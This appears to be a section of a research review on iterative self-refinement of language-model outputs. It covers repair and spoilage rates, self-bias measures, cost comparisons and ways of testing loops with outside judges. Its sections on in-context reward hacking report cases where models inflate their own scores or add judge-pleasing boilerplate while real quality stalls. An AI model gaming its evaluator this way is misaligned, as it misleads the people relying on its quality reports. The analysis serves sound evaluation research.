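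In the first task, the model decides whether a scientific abstract supports a claim and justifies its decision. Recall is the share of human-marked lines of evidence that the model quotes. In the second, the model selects the sentences of a privacy policy that answer a question. In the third, it explains how one sentence relates to another. The score is the share of human reasoning steps that its explanation covers.

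| Measure | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims, recall | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Privacy policies, recall | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Privacy policies, precision | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Sentence pairs, human reasoning covered | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

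Both recall scores rose mostly in the first three rounds. On privacy policies, though, precision (the share of selected sentences that belonged in the answer) fell by 15 points while recall rose by 21. The F1 score calculated from the two averages rose from about 0.54 to 0.59, a much smaller gain than in recall. The model also answered more of the 50 questions that the policies did not address, going from 21 at first to 33 by the end.

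On sentence pairs, adding the descriptions of flaws to the first prompt raised the score from 0.62 to 0.75, but after five rounds of revision it was slightly below 0.75. A better first prompt also helped more than the loop in constrained generation.

### When a second round helps more than the first

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Write, Execute, Refine*, revised skills, which are short written instructions that guide an agent in using software tools. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for the job revises each skill after a separate agent has tried to follow it. The model is given a record of what the agent did and whether it succeeded, so the feedback is external. The score is the percentage of test tasks that the agent completes.

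| Type of task | Original skill | One revision | Two revisions | Three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 63.16 | 60.53 | 71.05 | 68.42 |
| Trading | 78.94 | 86.84 | 86.84 | 89.47 |
| Travel | 62.16 | 67.57 | 70.27 | 67.57 |
| Vehicle | 64.86 | 67.57 | 78.38 | 75.68 |
| Average | 67.28 | 70.67 | 76.63 | 75.33 |

The second revision added 6.0 points, more than the 3.4 from the first. One of the paper's examples suggests why. The original skill failed in both trial runs. The first revision added an instruction to create a missing file before writing to it, which fixed the file error but left a calculation mistake. The second added an instruction to collect all the values first and round only the final result, and both runs then succeeded. Each trial gave the reviser new information about what was still wrong, whereas the second evaluation in a self-feedback loop has a new draft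 but no new facts.

The third revision lowered the average by 1.3 points, or about two of the 150 test tasks, so the drop could be chance. Trading improved while the other three areas got worse. The loop also depends on a competent reviser. When an untrained version of the same model revised the skills, the average was 66.61, below the score with the original skills and below the 68.83 that the agent scored with no skill.

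### Do larger models benefit from more rounds?

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared three model sizes over three rounds. Their method, I2S+, has a model draft its reasoning, suggest changes, review the suggestions and apply the best one. The model then answers from the revised reasoning. The table shows scores on two of the four tests, starting with the score without refinement. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1 marked the open-ended answers.

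| Model size | GPQA | Open-ended general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 59.60 → 60.40 → 61.21 → 63.03 | 66.64 → 67.80 → 67.84 → 68.40 |
| 7 billion | 53.30 → 55.16 → 54.66 → 54.05 | 51.72 → 48.88 → 49.28 → 48.20 |
| 1.7 billion | 40.30 → 41.21 → 41.61 → 42.42 | 57.16 → 56.00 → 56.72 → 56.64 |

The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, improved or held steady in every round on all four tests. The 7-billion-parameter model peaked after one or two rounds on three of them, and on open-ended questions every refined version scored below the unrefined one. The smallest model's results were uneven. It belongs to a different model family from the other two, so comparing the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models better isolates the effect of size.

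Wang and colleagues suspect that the open-ended results are weak because the scoring was noisy, since the judge compared each answer with a single reference. That may explain the small gains, but the largest model kept improving under the same judge.

In *RefineBench*, no model gained more than 2.6 points over four unaided revisions, which suggests that size alone doesn't help much. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a weaker model improved more than a stronger one. DeepSeek's correction rate stalled at 20% after the first round, while the weaker GPT-3.5 improved through the third and reached 68%. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper's explanation is that a strong model makes fewer errors, but those errors come from misunderstanding the problem, which a second look rarely fixes.

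Both results can be right. A larger model is probably better at repairing a given fault, but the faults in its drafts are also harder to repair. Whether a third round helps would then depend on which effect is stronger for the task.

### A model with two rates

A simple calculation shows why a loop can level off even if the evaluator and refiner work as well in round five as in round one. Suppose every text is either good or faulty. In each round, revision repairs a faulty text with probability $c$ and spoils a good one with probability $e$. If a share $a$ of the texts is good before the round, the share afterwards is

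$$a' = a(1-e) + (1-a)c$$

This is Zhang's formula for the net effect of one revision, applied repeatedly. The share stops changing when revision spoils as many texts as it repairs, so that $ae = (1-a)c$. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+e}$$

The distance from this limit shrinks by the same factor every round:

$$a_t = a^* + (1-c-e)^t\,(a_0 - a^*)$$

If each round of revision repairs 20% of faulty texts and spoils 5% of good ones, then $c = 0.20$ and $e = 0.05$. The share of good texts approaches $0.20/0.25 = 0.80$, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap.

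| Share of good texts at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.80 |

The same loop improves weak drafts and damages strong ones. A developer who tested it on weak drafts and then used it on strong ones would make the texts worse with every round.

The texts can also keep changing after the curve flattens. At the limit of 0.80, each round still spoils 4% of all the texts and repairs another 4%, so the last draft of any one text may be worse than an earlier one.

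In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same equation and tested it with eight models and eight datasets. They measured the starting accuracy and the two rates from a single round, then used them to predict the accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. When they changed the starting accuracy artificially, accuracy still converged to the same value, as the equation predicts.

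The tests covered mathematics, code, reading questions and following exact instructions, but not essays. The loop was also simpler than Self-Refine's, since the prompt repeated the question and the model saw only its latest answer.

If revision never spoils a good answer, then $e = 0$ and the share of good answers climbs towards 100%. This is why loops that use the answer key to decide what to revise look so effective. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) works through an example from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 first got 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right. When the loop used the key to leave right answers unrevised, the total rose to 195, so revision repaired exactly four. Without the key, the total fell to 183 after one round. Revision therefore spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers, but the totals don't show exactly how many.

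### Are the rates really constant?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruct-of-Reflection*, counted how many wrong answers were corrected and how many right answers were made wrong in each of four rounds, again on school mathematics. They compared GPT-3.5's ordinary self-correction with their own method, which uses another model call to choose between the old and new answers when they differ. That call can also stop the loop or request a new attempt. The figures below are their counts converted to percentages.

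| Round | Self-correction: repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy after | With selection: repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | 9.1 | 76.3 | 27.2 | 2.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 5.9 | 76.7 | 20.0 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 5.7 | 75.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 84.4 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 3.1 | 75.8 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 84.6 |

Both methods started at 78.3% accuracy. Self-correction fixed wrong answers at more than twice the rate at which it spoiled right ones, but accuracy still fell because far more answers were right to begin with. In the first round, the method with selection fixed only slightly more wrong answers but spoiled far fewer right ones, which accounts for most of its advantage.

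Both rates of self-correction fell after the first round, probably because the easiest changes happened first. If the rates had stayed constant over all four rounds, the final accuracy would have been 73.4%, lower than the actual 75.8%.

For example, suppose half of the faulty texts have a 40% chance of repair in each round, the other half can't be repaired, and revision never spoils a good text. The first round repairs 20% of the faulty texts on average. The second repairs only 15% of the texts still faulty, because many of the easy cases have already been fixed, and the third repairs about 11%. The loop reaches a plateau as the repairable texts run out.

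Constrained generation in Self-Refine may be a case of this. Each required word is either present or missing, so the two-rate model should apply to words. When fitted to the first two rounds, the model predicts 50.3% coverage after the third, close to the actual 49.7%. But the fit also implies that each revision dropped about a fifth of the words already in place, which seems too many. Perhaps the loop dropped few words, and some were hard to fit into the sentence. Both explanations are consistent with the average scores, so a developer would need to record which faults each round fixed and introduced to tell them apart.

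Gains in later rounds also depend on which texts are still in the loop. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a model decides when to accept its own answer. The longer an answer had been in the loop, the worse the model was at recognising that it was right. The model accepts the obviously right answers early, so the right answers that remain are those it has already misjudged at least once, and each further round risks making them worse.

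### How good must a loop be to break even?

Revision raises the share of good texts, $a$, only if $a$ starts below $c/(c+e)$, where $c$ is the fraction of faulty texts that revision repairs and $e$ is the fraction of good texts that it spoils. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng write the same condition as $c/e > a/(1-a)$. Reitich points out that when 95% of the texts are already good, a loop that spoils more than about 5.3% of the good ones lowers the share of good texts even if it repairs every faulty one.

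*AMTFV* (2026), a method that uses software tools to check mathematical answers, corrected 18.4% of wrong answers and made 2.8% of right ones wrong between the first and final answers. Two versions of a competing method, ProgCo, corrected 9.4% and 12.2% of wrong answers and made 3.7% and 4.2% of right ones wrong. These figures imply that AMTFV would raise overall accuracy if the starting accuracy were below about 87%, compared with about 72% and 74% for the two versions of ProgCo.

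We can't assume that rates measured on one task will hold for another. Reitich used rates from a mixed set of arithmetic problems to predict accuracy on a new set. The average error was 0.8 percentage points when the mix of difficulty stayed the same, but 7.1 points when all the new problems came from one level of difficulty. Measuring the rates separately for each level cut the latter error to 3.8 points. Similarly, rates measured on a hospital's short notices could mislead a developer who wants to revise its long leaflets.

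The refiner's context also affects the rates. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from another model, Llama broke 100. The experiment used code, and the other model's material may have been poor, but the result shows that adding context can do harm even when the draft and instructions stay the same.

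### Why prose doesn't fit neatly

Reitich's method requires the same yes-or-no test of success before and after revision. A developer can create one for prose by setting a pass mark, such as "all six items are present and every fact is correct", but the choice of pass mark can change the result. Suppose revision raises one essay from 6 to 7 out of 10 and lowers another from 9 to 8, leaving the average unchanged. With a pass mark of 7, revision has repaired one essay and spoiled none, but with a pass mark of 9, it has spoiled one and repaired none.

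A single rate also combines faults that respond differently to revision. Revision may be good at replacing difficult words but poor at correcting facts, so the share of plainly worded notices could rise for several rounds while the share of accurate ones falls. Separate rates for each criterion would show this but would miss cases where fixing one fault causes another.

The equation assumes that only the current state matters, but Self-Refine's refiner also receives the earlier drafts and comments. That history could help the refiner avoid repeating a mistake or could distract it, so the repair rate may differ between rounds one and four even for equally difficult faults. For prose, the two-rate model is most useful as a warning that revision has to preserve what is already good. Its predictions for a particular essay loop need testing on that loop.

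### What gets worse over many rounds?

Repeated revision could move a text away from its subject, remove details or make its style more uniform. Few studies have measured these effects directly over successive rounds, and the evidence is strongest for drift from the subject.

Dewri measured drift in the privacy-policy task by arranging the themes of the policies along a line, with related themes next to each other. Each wrongly selected sentence is scored by the number of steps between its theme and the question's theme, so a sentence on a neighbouring theme scores 1. The average rose from 0.69 for the first answers to 1.07, 1.30 and 1.39 over the first three rounds, then was 1.37 and 1.36 in the last two.

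Most of the drift happened early, and only the first round's increase was statistically significant. The prompt had described both straying into other themes and missing information as flaws, and the model apparently responded to the second by adding sentences. Most of the wrong selections were on nearby themes. The task involves choosing sentences rather than writing them, so it gives only a rough idea of how far an essay might drift.

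In the *ReFeed* experiments, revising summaries for conciseness removed much of what an earlier revision for completeness had added. A loop could lose detail in the same way, a little each round, and the loss would be hard to measure. For example, one round might shorten "Do not change your usual medicines unless your doctor tells you to" in a patient notice to "Take your usual medicines". The shorter version is plainer and passes a check that the notice mentions medicines, but it gives the wrong advice to patients whose doctor has told them to stop a medicine.

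Later rounds are unlikely to restore the exception if the evaluator and refiner no longer have the original wording or the leaflet. In the two-rate model, the repair rate for lost details is then close to zero, and so is the limit. A loop that lost 3% of the remaining details in each round and restored none would keep 86% of them after five rounds and 74% after ten. Self-Refine is partly protected because its refiner still receives the first draft, but its evaluator doesn't, so the feedback may never mention the loss.

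The evidence that repeated revision makes style more uniform is indirect. Yang and colleagues found that final accuracy after repeated self-correction didn't depend on starting accuracy. If something similar happens to style, then after enough rounds a text's style would depend less on the first draft and more on the reviser's habits. Tao and colleagues saw a related effect when models pulled film ratings towards their own usual guess. Neither group measured style, so this remains a plausible guess.

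### Can the gain outlast the loop?

A loop leaves the model unchanged, but training a model on the revised texts can make the gain last.

For Constitutional AI in 2022, Anthropic took a model trained to be helpful and gave it requests designed to produce harmful answers. The researchers had the model criticise each answer according to a written principle and then revise it. They repeated this several times with randomly chosen principles, then trained a model on the revised answers mixed with ordinary helpful ones. Without any revision, the new model gave less harmful answers than the original.

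The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones brought smaller improvements. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, but scores that measured only helpfulness fell. The trained model was also less helpful than the original, so training can preserve the loss of helpfulness along with the gain in harmlessness.

In the more recent *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, a writer trained on revisions scored 75.96 on its first drafts, slightly more than the 75.11 that the untrained writer reached after a full round with the best critic. The scores came from an automatic evaluator, but the student readers also preferred the trained writer, which suggests that the improvement was real.

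Peng and colleagues trained the reviser instead of the writer. In the later of three training phases, the model practised on skills it had already revised. They kept cases where the same skill had led to one successful run and one failure, so the model could compare the two and work out what the instructions lacked. With two revisions at test time, the average score rose from 69.35 after the first phase to 71.29 after the second and 76.63 after the third. The final model has only 4 billion parameters but beat GPT-5.5 in the same role by 1.35 points. The lasting gain is in the model's ability to revise, so a new skill still has to go through the loop.

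## Do judges outside the loop see the same improvement?

Outside judges usually confirm only part of the improvement that a loop's own scores show, and sometimes none of it. The clearest experiment with human readers dates from 2024 and used models that are now old. Tests on newer models mostly use other models as judges instead of people.

### How a loop exploits its evaluator's mistakes

A revision can raise an evaluator's score by improving the text or by adding something the evaluator overrates. The second is called reward hacking. It is best known from training, where a model's parameters adapt to a flawed score, but it can also happen without training. In this case, called in-context reward hacking, the evaluator's scores rise over the rounds of revision while quality as people judge it stalls or falls.

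Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the gap between score and quality as

$$g = \hat{J} - J$$

where $\hat{J}$ is the average score and $J$ the average true quality on the same scale. A large gap can be harmless. If the evaluator gives every draft one point too many, it still ranks the drafts correctly. The trouble starts when the error differs from draft to draft, because the loop can then raise its score by moving towards drafts that the evaluator overrates.

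A simple calculation shows why this gets worse in later rounds. Suppose a revision changes the quality of a text by $\Delta q$ and the evaluator's error by $\Delta e$, so that the score changes by $\Delta s = \Delta q + \Delta e$. If the two changes are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, the expected real improvement is

$$E[\Delta q \mid \Delta s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,\Delta s$$

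While a draft still has obvious faults, revisions differ a lot in quality. If $\sigma_q = 2$ and $\sigma_e = 1$, then on average 80% of a rise in score is real. Once the obvious faults are gone, $\sigma_q$ might drop to 0.5, and then only 20% of the rise is real on average.

The calculation assumes that the refiner doesn't systematically make changes that the evaluator overrates. This assumption is doubtful when one model does both jobs. A model that scores ornate wording as vivid detail will probably add ornate wording when told to add detail, and then give the revision a higher score. The average $\Delta e$ is then above zero, and the score can rise even if the text doesn't improve.

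Separate models can also produce this result. In one of Wahi's examples, an optimiser rewrote the instructions for a model that finds defects and explains them. The share of explanations that a model judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects didn't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in which the new instructions led the model to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of keywords that the judge scored favourably.

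Some direct evidence suggests that a model's errors as a writer and as a judge overlap, though it comes from reasoning about audio recordings. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had six models look for mistakes in their own reasoning and in other models' reasoning. Four were worse at judging their own, and the gap was largest for the two strongest open models.

### The college essay experiment

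Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on prose. They ran five rounds of evaluation and revision on each of 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, evaluated and revised the essays. It scored conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style from 1 to 10, and also gave an overall score.

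Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds were included in the evaluator's and refiner's contexts. Each role had either one or three, which makes four combinations. With 23 essays, each model produced 92 sequences of drafts.

Three raters scored each essay with the same rubric. They came from a pool of 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities, all of whom had passed a trial on essays of known quality. Each rater scored at most one draft from any sequence and saw none of the comments that had led to it. An offline copy of the evaluator also scored each essay without the history, and its scores did not affect the loop.

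For GPT-3.5, the in-loop evaluator and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The evaluator's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for conventions. On the other three criteria, the human scores either stopped improving after one round or dropped in the last few rounds.

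The paper's sample GPT-3.5 sequence gives an idea of how this happens. The evaluator also scored originality in this example.

| Criterion | Original essay | First revision | Second revision | Third revision (no changes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Details | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Originality | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Conventions | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The first comments were requests for vivid sensory description. The refiner mostly paraphrased, and it even replaced the image of "a shadow enveloping me" with a plain statement of disappointment. The evaluator still raised the score for details from 5 to 8 and praised the vivid sensory descriptions. The second revision changed a few words in the opening and added two general sentences about leadership at the end. The third left the text unchanged, but the score for details fell by two points.

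The offline copy's scores stayed close to the human ones. If the revised essays had contained features that GPT-3.5 generally overrates, the offline copy should have scored them too high as well. Much of the inflation therefore seems to come from judging inside the conversation. For example, an evaluator that has just asked for more detail may score the next draft higher because it appears to respond to that request.

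This explanation doesn't fit all the results either. The gap between in-loop and human scores was clear when the evaluator and refiner received the same amount of history, and it was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When the amounts differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one role then had more history than in the one-round condition. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. But each combination had only 23 essays, so the test could have missed a real gap. Giving the two roles different histories is a simple precaution, but it can't be relied on to solve the problem.

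GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Its in-loop scores still looked inflated, but the human scores rose in the later rounds too. The experiment tested only two models, so it can't show whether GPT-4's greater capability was the reason.

### How to measure self-bias

Self-bias is a model's tendency to rate its own text higher than independent judges do. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured it with two statistics. The first is the average overestimate. If $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the model's score for text $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the true score, then

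$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(E[\hat{\theta}_i] - \theta_i\right)$$

An average can hide a lopsided pattern. Suppose a model overrates one text by 2 points and underrates two others by 1 point each. The bias is zero, but the errors are not symmetrical. The second statistic, distance skewness, picks this up. Let $e_i$ be the model's error on text $i$. Over all pairs of texts, $D$ is the total of the differences $|e_i - e_j|$ and $S$ is the total of the sums $|e_i + e_j|$. Then

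$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{D}{S}$$

The skewness is 0 when the errors are symmetrical around zero and 1 when they are all the same and on one side. For the three texts above, $D$ is 12 and $S$ is 16, so the skewness is 0.25.

Xu and colleagues ran up to ten rounds on three tasks, which were constrained generation, mathematics, and translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. They tested six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. For most translations, they used an automatic comparison with a reference translation instead of human scores. One graduate student also checked 50 Yoruba translations per model from before the first round and 50 from after the tenth. Scores ranged from −25 to 0.

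| Model | Bias at the start | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness at the start | Skewness after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any model's translations, so the growth in bias came from the models' higher scores for their own work. In one case, the correct translation was about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote about four rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, it changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but still said the rats had developed diabetes. GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

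Random variation in the scores, rather than favouritism, may explain part of the growth. The loop accepted a revision only if the model's own score went up. If those scores vary at random, this rule keeps drafts that scored high by chance, and the recorded score rises even when quality stays the same. The same can happen when a model picks the best of several drafts. For LLaMA2-7B, the bias rose from 8.75 with one draft to 20.9 when the model chose among 32.

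On constrained generation, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained every required word rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, then stopped improving. The model's own estimate of that share rose much faster. The translations also became more fluent and easier to understand according to another automatic measure, which is useful if the developer wants fluency, but mistakes in a fluent translation are harder to notice.

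The models also seemed to favour their own style. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase translations by another system. The paraphrases were less accurate, but the models' scores didn't reflect this, and the bias of all three went up.

Using a larger model and adding external feedback both reduced self-bias, and external feedback had a much larger effect. In the LLaMA2 family, the bias of the 70-billion-parameter model levelled off after the fifth round, while that of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models kept growing. The external feedback came from a separate program that compared each translation with the reference and reported the location, type and severity of each error, without giving the correction. GPT-4 then fixed the mice example in two revisions, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. Because the program relied on a reference translation, this result shows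 more about how well GPT-4 corrects errors that have been pointed out than about what a developer could achieve on a new text, which would have no reference.

### Does every model overrate its own text?

Self-bias varies so much between models that an average is of little use for choosing an evaluator. In *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), four models rewrote questions and source passages so that the passage was ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed in a specified way. Each model then checked its own rewrites and the other models' rewrites. On the single-document set, models approved an average of 91.0% of their own rewrites and 82.1% of those by other models.

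Claude Sonnet 4 judged its own rewrites more harshly than the other models did, passing only 75.7% of them while the others passed 97.3%. At the other extreme, one model passed its own rewrites at a rate 25.8 percentage points higher than its peers did. The models also disagreed widely about what counted as acceptable, so a peer's verdict can't be assumed correct. Muhamed and colleagues kept a rewrite only if all four models approved it.

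Alexander (2026) found a similar spread in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*. Seven models wrote projects that included code and a short paper, and all seven graded the final versions. The table gives each model's score for its own work minus the average from the other six.

| Model | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +37 |
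| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −7 |

These differences mix self-bias with how strict each model is in general. Gemini and Haiku gave nearly every model high marks, while Opus gave low marks to almost all of them. A model can also overrate its own work because it is a poor judge of work at that level. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that correcting for evaluator quality reduced apparent self-preference on a set of math problems by almost 99%. But on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of eleven models still significantly preferred their own answers. The cause hardly matters for a loop, because an evaluator that overrates a draft will miss its faults.

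### Has anyone repeated the essay experiment?

Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment on current models with human readers. Newer studies either test a loop with outside models as judges or use human readers on a different kind of task.

Alexander's experiment comes closest to testing this on current models. Each writer revised its project twice using a grader's scores and comments on a 26-item rubric. The average score from the loop's own graders rose from 59% to 76%. The average from the six models other than the writer rose from 58% to 73%, so most of the gain also appeared in their scores. But in most runs one of those six had also been the loop's grader, and all six used the same rubric the writer had. Haiku 4.5 alone, as a writer, accounts for nearly 6 of the 15 points, largely because graders pointed out that it had broken a rule against made-up data. The strongest writers,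 Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, gained only 1 and 3 points.

Alexander also planted errors in one project that had scored 95% on average. A false headline result and tests that checked nothing each lowered the score only to 92%. Presenting an association as a causal effect lowered it to 93%. Only made-up data lowered it by a large amount, and Haiku 4.5 still gave that version full marks. Six of the seven graders broadly agreed on which projects were better, so agreement among judges doesn't guarantee that any of them checked the facts.

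Random variation can also look like improvement. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran ten rounds of review and editing on 984 research papers, with Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor. As a control, they had the model review the unedited papers again. The table gives the percentage of papers whose overall score was higher, the same or lower at the end.

| Editing | Higher | Same | Lower |
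|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 44.7 | 28.2 |
| Surface changes only | 36.0 | 41.7 | 22.4 |
| No explicit limit on changes | 30.6 | 44.1 | 25.3 |
| Fabrication allowed | 35.6 | 35.9 | 28.5 |

After surface editing, 36% of the papers scored higher, but so did 27% in the control, which had no editing, so the effect of editing on the scores was small. Hatzel and colleagues couldn't tell whether this effect reflected better papers, because the same model had edited and scored them. They call for a study in which people review both versions.

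Several smaller studies did use people, with mixed results:

- In *CAF-Gen* (2026), a loop builds structured maps of the arguments in essays. Its acceptance rate by model reviewers rose from 34.6% to 91.3%. The researchers compared ten first versions with the final ones and thought the final one better every time.
- For the stories in *LLM Review*, average human and model scores differed by no more than 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 5. This is good evidence that a model judge can match people on text from a loop, though it doesn't compare the final stories with their first drafts.
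- *Aegix Pulse* (2026) tested four differences between versions of a system that writes and revises branded content. Only one went in the same direction for people and for the model judge. The judge was very consistent with itself, with at least 97% of repeated scores within one point, while the two human reviewers agreed no better than chance on two of the criteria.

These results are compatible with some loops working and others failing. The essay experiment is good evidence that in-context reward hacking can happen in prose, but we can't infer much from it about how often this happens with a model like Opus 5.5, which seems to judge its own work more harshly than GPT-3.5 did.

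### Testing a loop with an outside judge

A developer can test whether a particular loop works by comparing its first drafts with its final ones, using a judge that played no part in the loop. For the hospital's patient notices, the judge could be a panel of patients, a model or both.

If the judge is a model, it should come from a different family than the writer and the evaluator. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that models also favour text from their own family and from models that work similarly. The judge's context should contain the request, the leaflet and the texts, but none of the loop's comments. Developers must not use its verdicts to select drafts, end the loop or change the prompts. If they adjust a prompt to get better verdicts, the judge becomes part of the optimisation, and the next test needs new texts and preferably a new judge.

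People should check a sample of the judge model's verdicts, and the sample should contain texts that nobody used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, for example, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it but only 51.9% of the time on the full set. It makes sense to concentrate on the verdicts that decide the result. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, two of the researchers checked 30 cases in which the judge had ruled that a revision broke something previously correct, and they agreed with at least 95% of its verdicts.

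The judge should then compare the first and final versions side by side, without knowing which is which. Pairwise comparison avoids problems caused by some judges being stricter than others. When Alexander's graders marked 56 student projects, GPT-6 Sol's marks were 48 points below the teaching assistants' on average, although the two sets of marks were clearly correlated. If the judge is a model, the program should show it each pair in both orders and count a tie if its preference changes with the order.

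With few pairs, one version can win noticeably more often by chance. If the two versions are equally good, the final version's share of wins has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$ over $n$ pairs without ties. With 100 pairs, that share will fall between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a 60% win rate is only borderline evidence of improvement. With 30 pairs, the range is roughly 32% to 68%.

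As a control, the developer can ask the refiner to reword some first drafts without improving them and include these paraphrases in the comparison. If the judge prefers the paraphrases about as often as the loop's final drafts, it is probably rewarding the model's style.

Length needs a separate check, because loops tend to add text. The median paper in Alexander's experiment grew from about 3,600 words to 4,300. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), answers also got wordier when they were refined repeatedly with no judge to reject bad revisions. The ninth answer beat the sixth only 40% of the time.

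Suppose the judge prefers the final notice in 62 of 100 pairs. In 60 of those pairs the final notice is more than 10% longer, and it wins 45. In the other 40 pairs the lengths are similar, and it wins 17, which is fewer than half. The whole advantage therefore comes from the longer notices. That could still be a real improvement if the extra words are the missing advice on diabetes, so someone has to read what the loop added.

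The last check is for qualities that the loop's rubric leaves out. The developer should list these before reading any results, since a good score makes a loss easy to overlook. Pan and colleagues describe related work in which a loop made tweets more engaging but also more toxic. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to find scientific texts clearer and more exciting after a model had improved them once, but they were divided on whether the texts seemed trustworthy and authentic, which a rubric that rewards clarity would miss.

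For the patient notice, the list would include exceptions, such as following a doctor's advice to stop a medicine, and facts unrelated to the loop's comments, in case a revision changed them by accident. A model judge shouldn't assess the notice only by whether it sounds right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that judges without a reference answer reward plausibility. When the judge had to give its own answer before assessing the candidate's, its rate of accepting wrong answers fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. The hospital's judge could write down from the leaflet what patients may drink before it reads either notice, which would make "water or black coffee" much harder to miss.

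## Does a loop beat other uses of the same computation?

On mathematics and factual questions, independent attempts or one long reasoning pass have mostly done as well as a loop or better when given the same amount of computation. It is still unclear whether a loop is better for prose, because the studies of open-ended writing gave the competing methods different amounts of computation.

Comparing a loop with a single draft is unfair because four rounds of Self-Refine take nine model calls and a single draft takes one. If the refined text is better, the criticism may have helped, or eight more calls of almost any kind might have done the same. A developer should compare the loop with the best alternative that costs as much:

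- Best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n independent drafts and a judge picks one. For short answers, a program can skip the judge and return the most common answer.
- One longer reasoning pass, in which a single call writes more intermediate steps before it answers.
- A stronger model, used once.
- Revision without critique, in which the model rewrites its draft without any comments on it.

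### What four rounds cost

Suppose a task takes up 500 tokens, each draft 1,000 and each set of comments 300, ignoring the standing instructions in each prompt. The first call reads 500 tokens and writes 1,000. Each evaluation reads the task and the latest draft, 1,500 tokens, and writes 300. Self-Refine's refiner reads the whole history, so the four revisions read 1,800, 3,100, 4,400 and 5,700 tokens.

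| Procedure | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Four Self-Refine rounds, full history | 9 | 21,500 | 6,200 |
| Four rounds, latest draft and comments only | 9 | 13,700 | 6,200 |
| Four revisions without comments, latest draft only | 5 | 6,500 | 5,000 |
| Five independent drafts, before judging | 5 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Five independent drafts and one judging call | 6 | 8,000 | 5,300 |

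For $R$ rounds, a task of $T$ tokens, drafts of $D$ and comments of $F$, the full-history loop reads

$$(2R+1)\,T + R\,D + (D+F)\,\frac{R(R+1)}{2}$$

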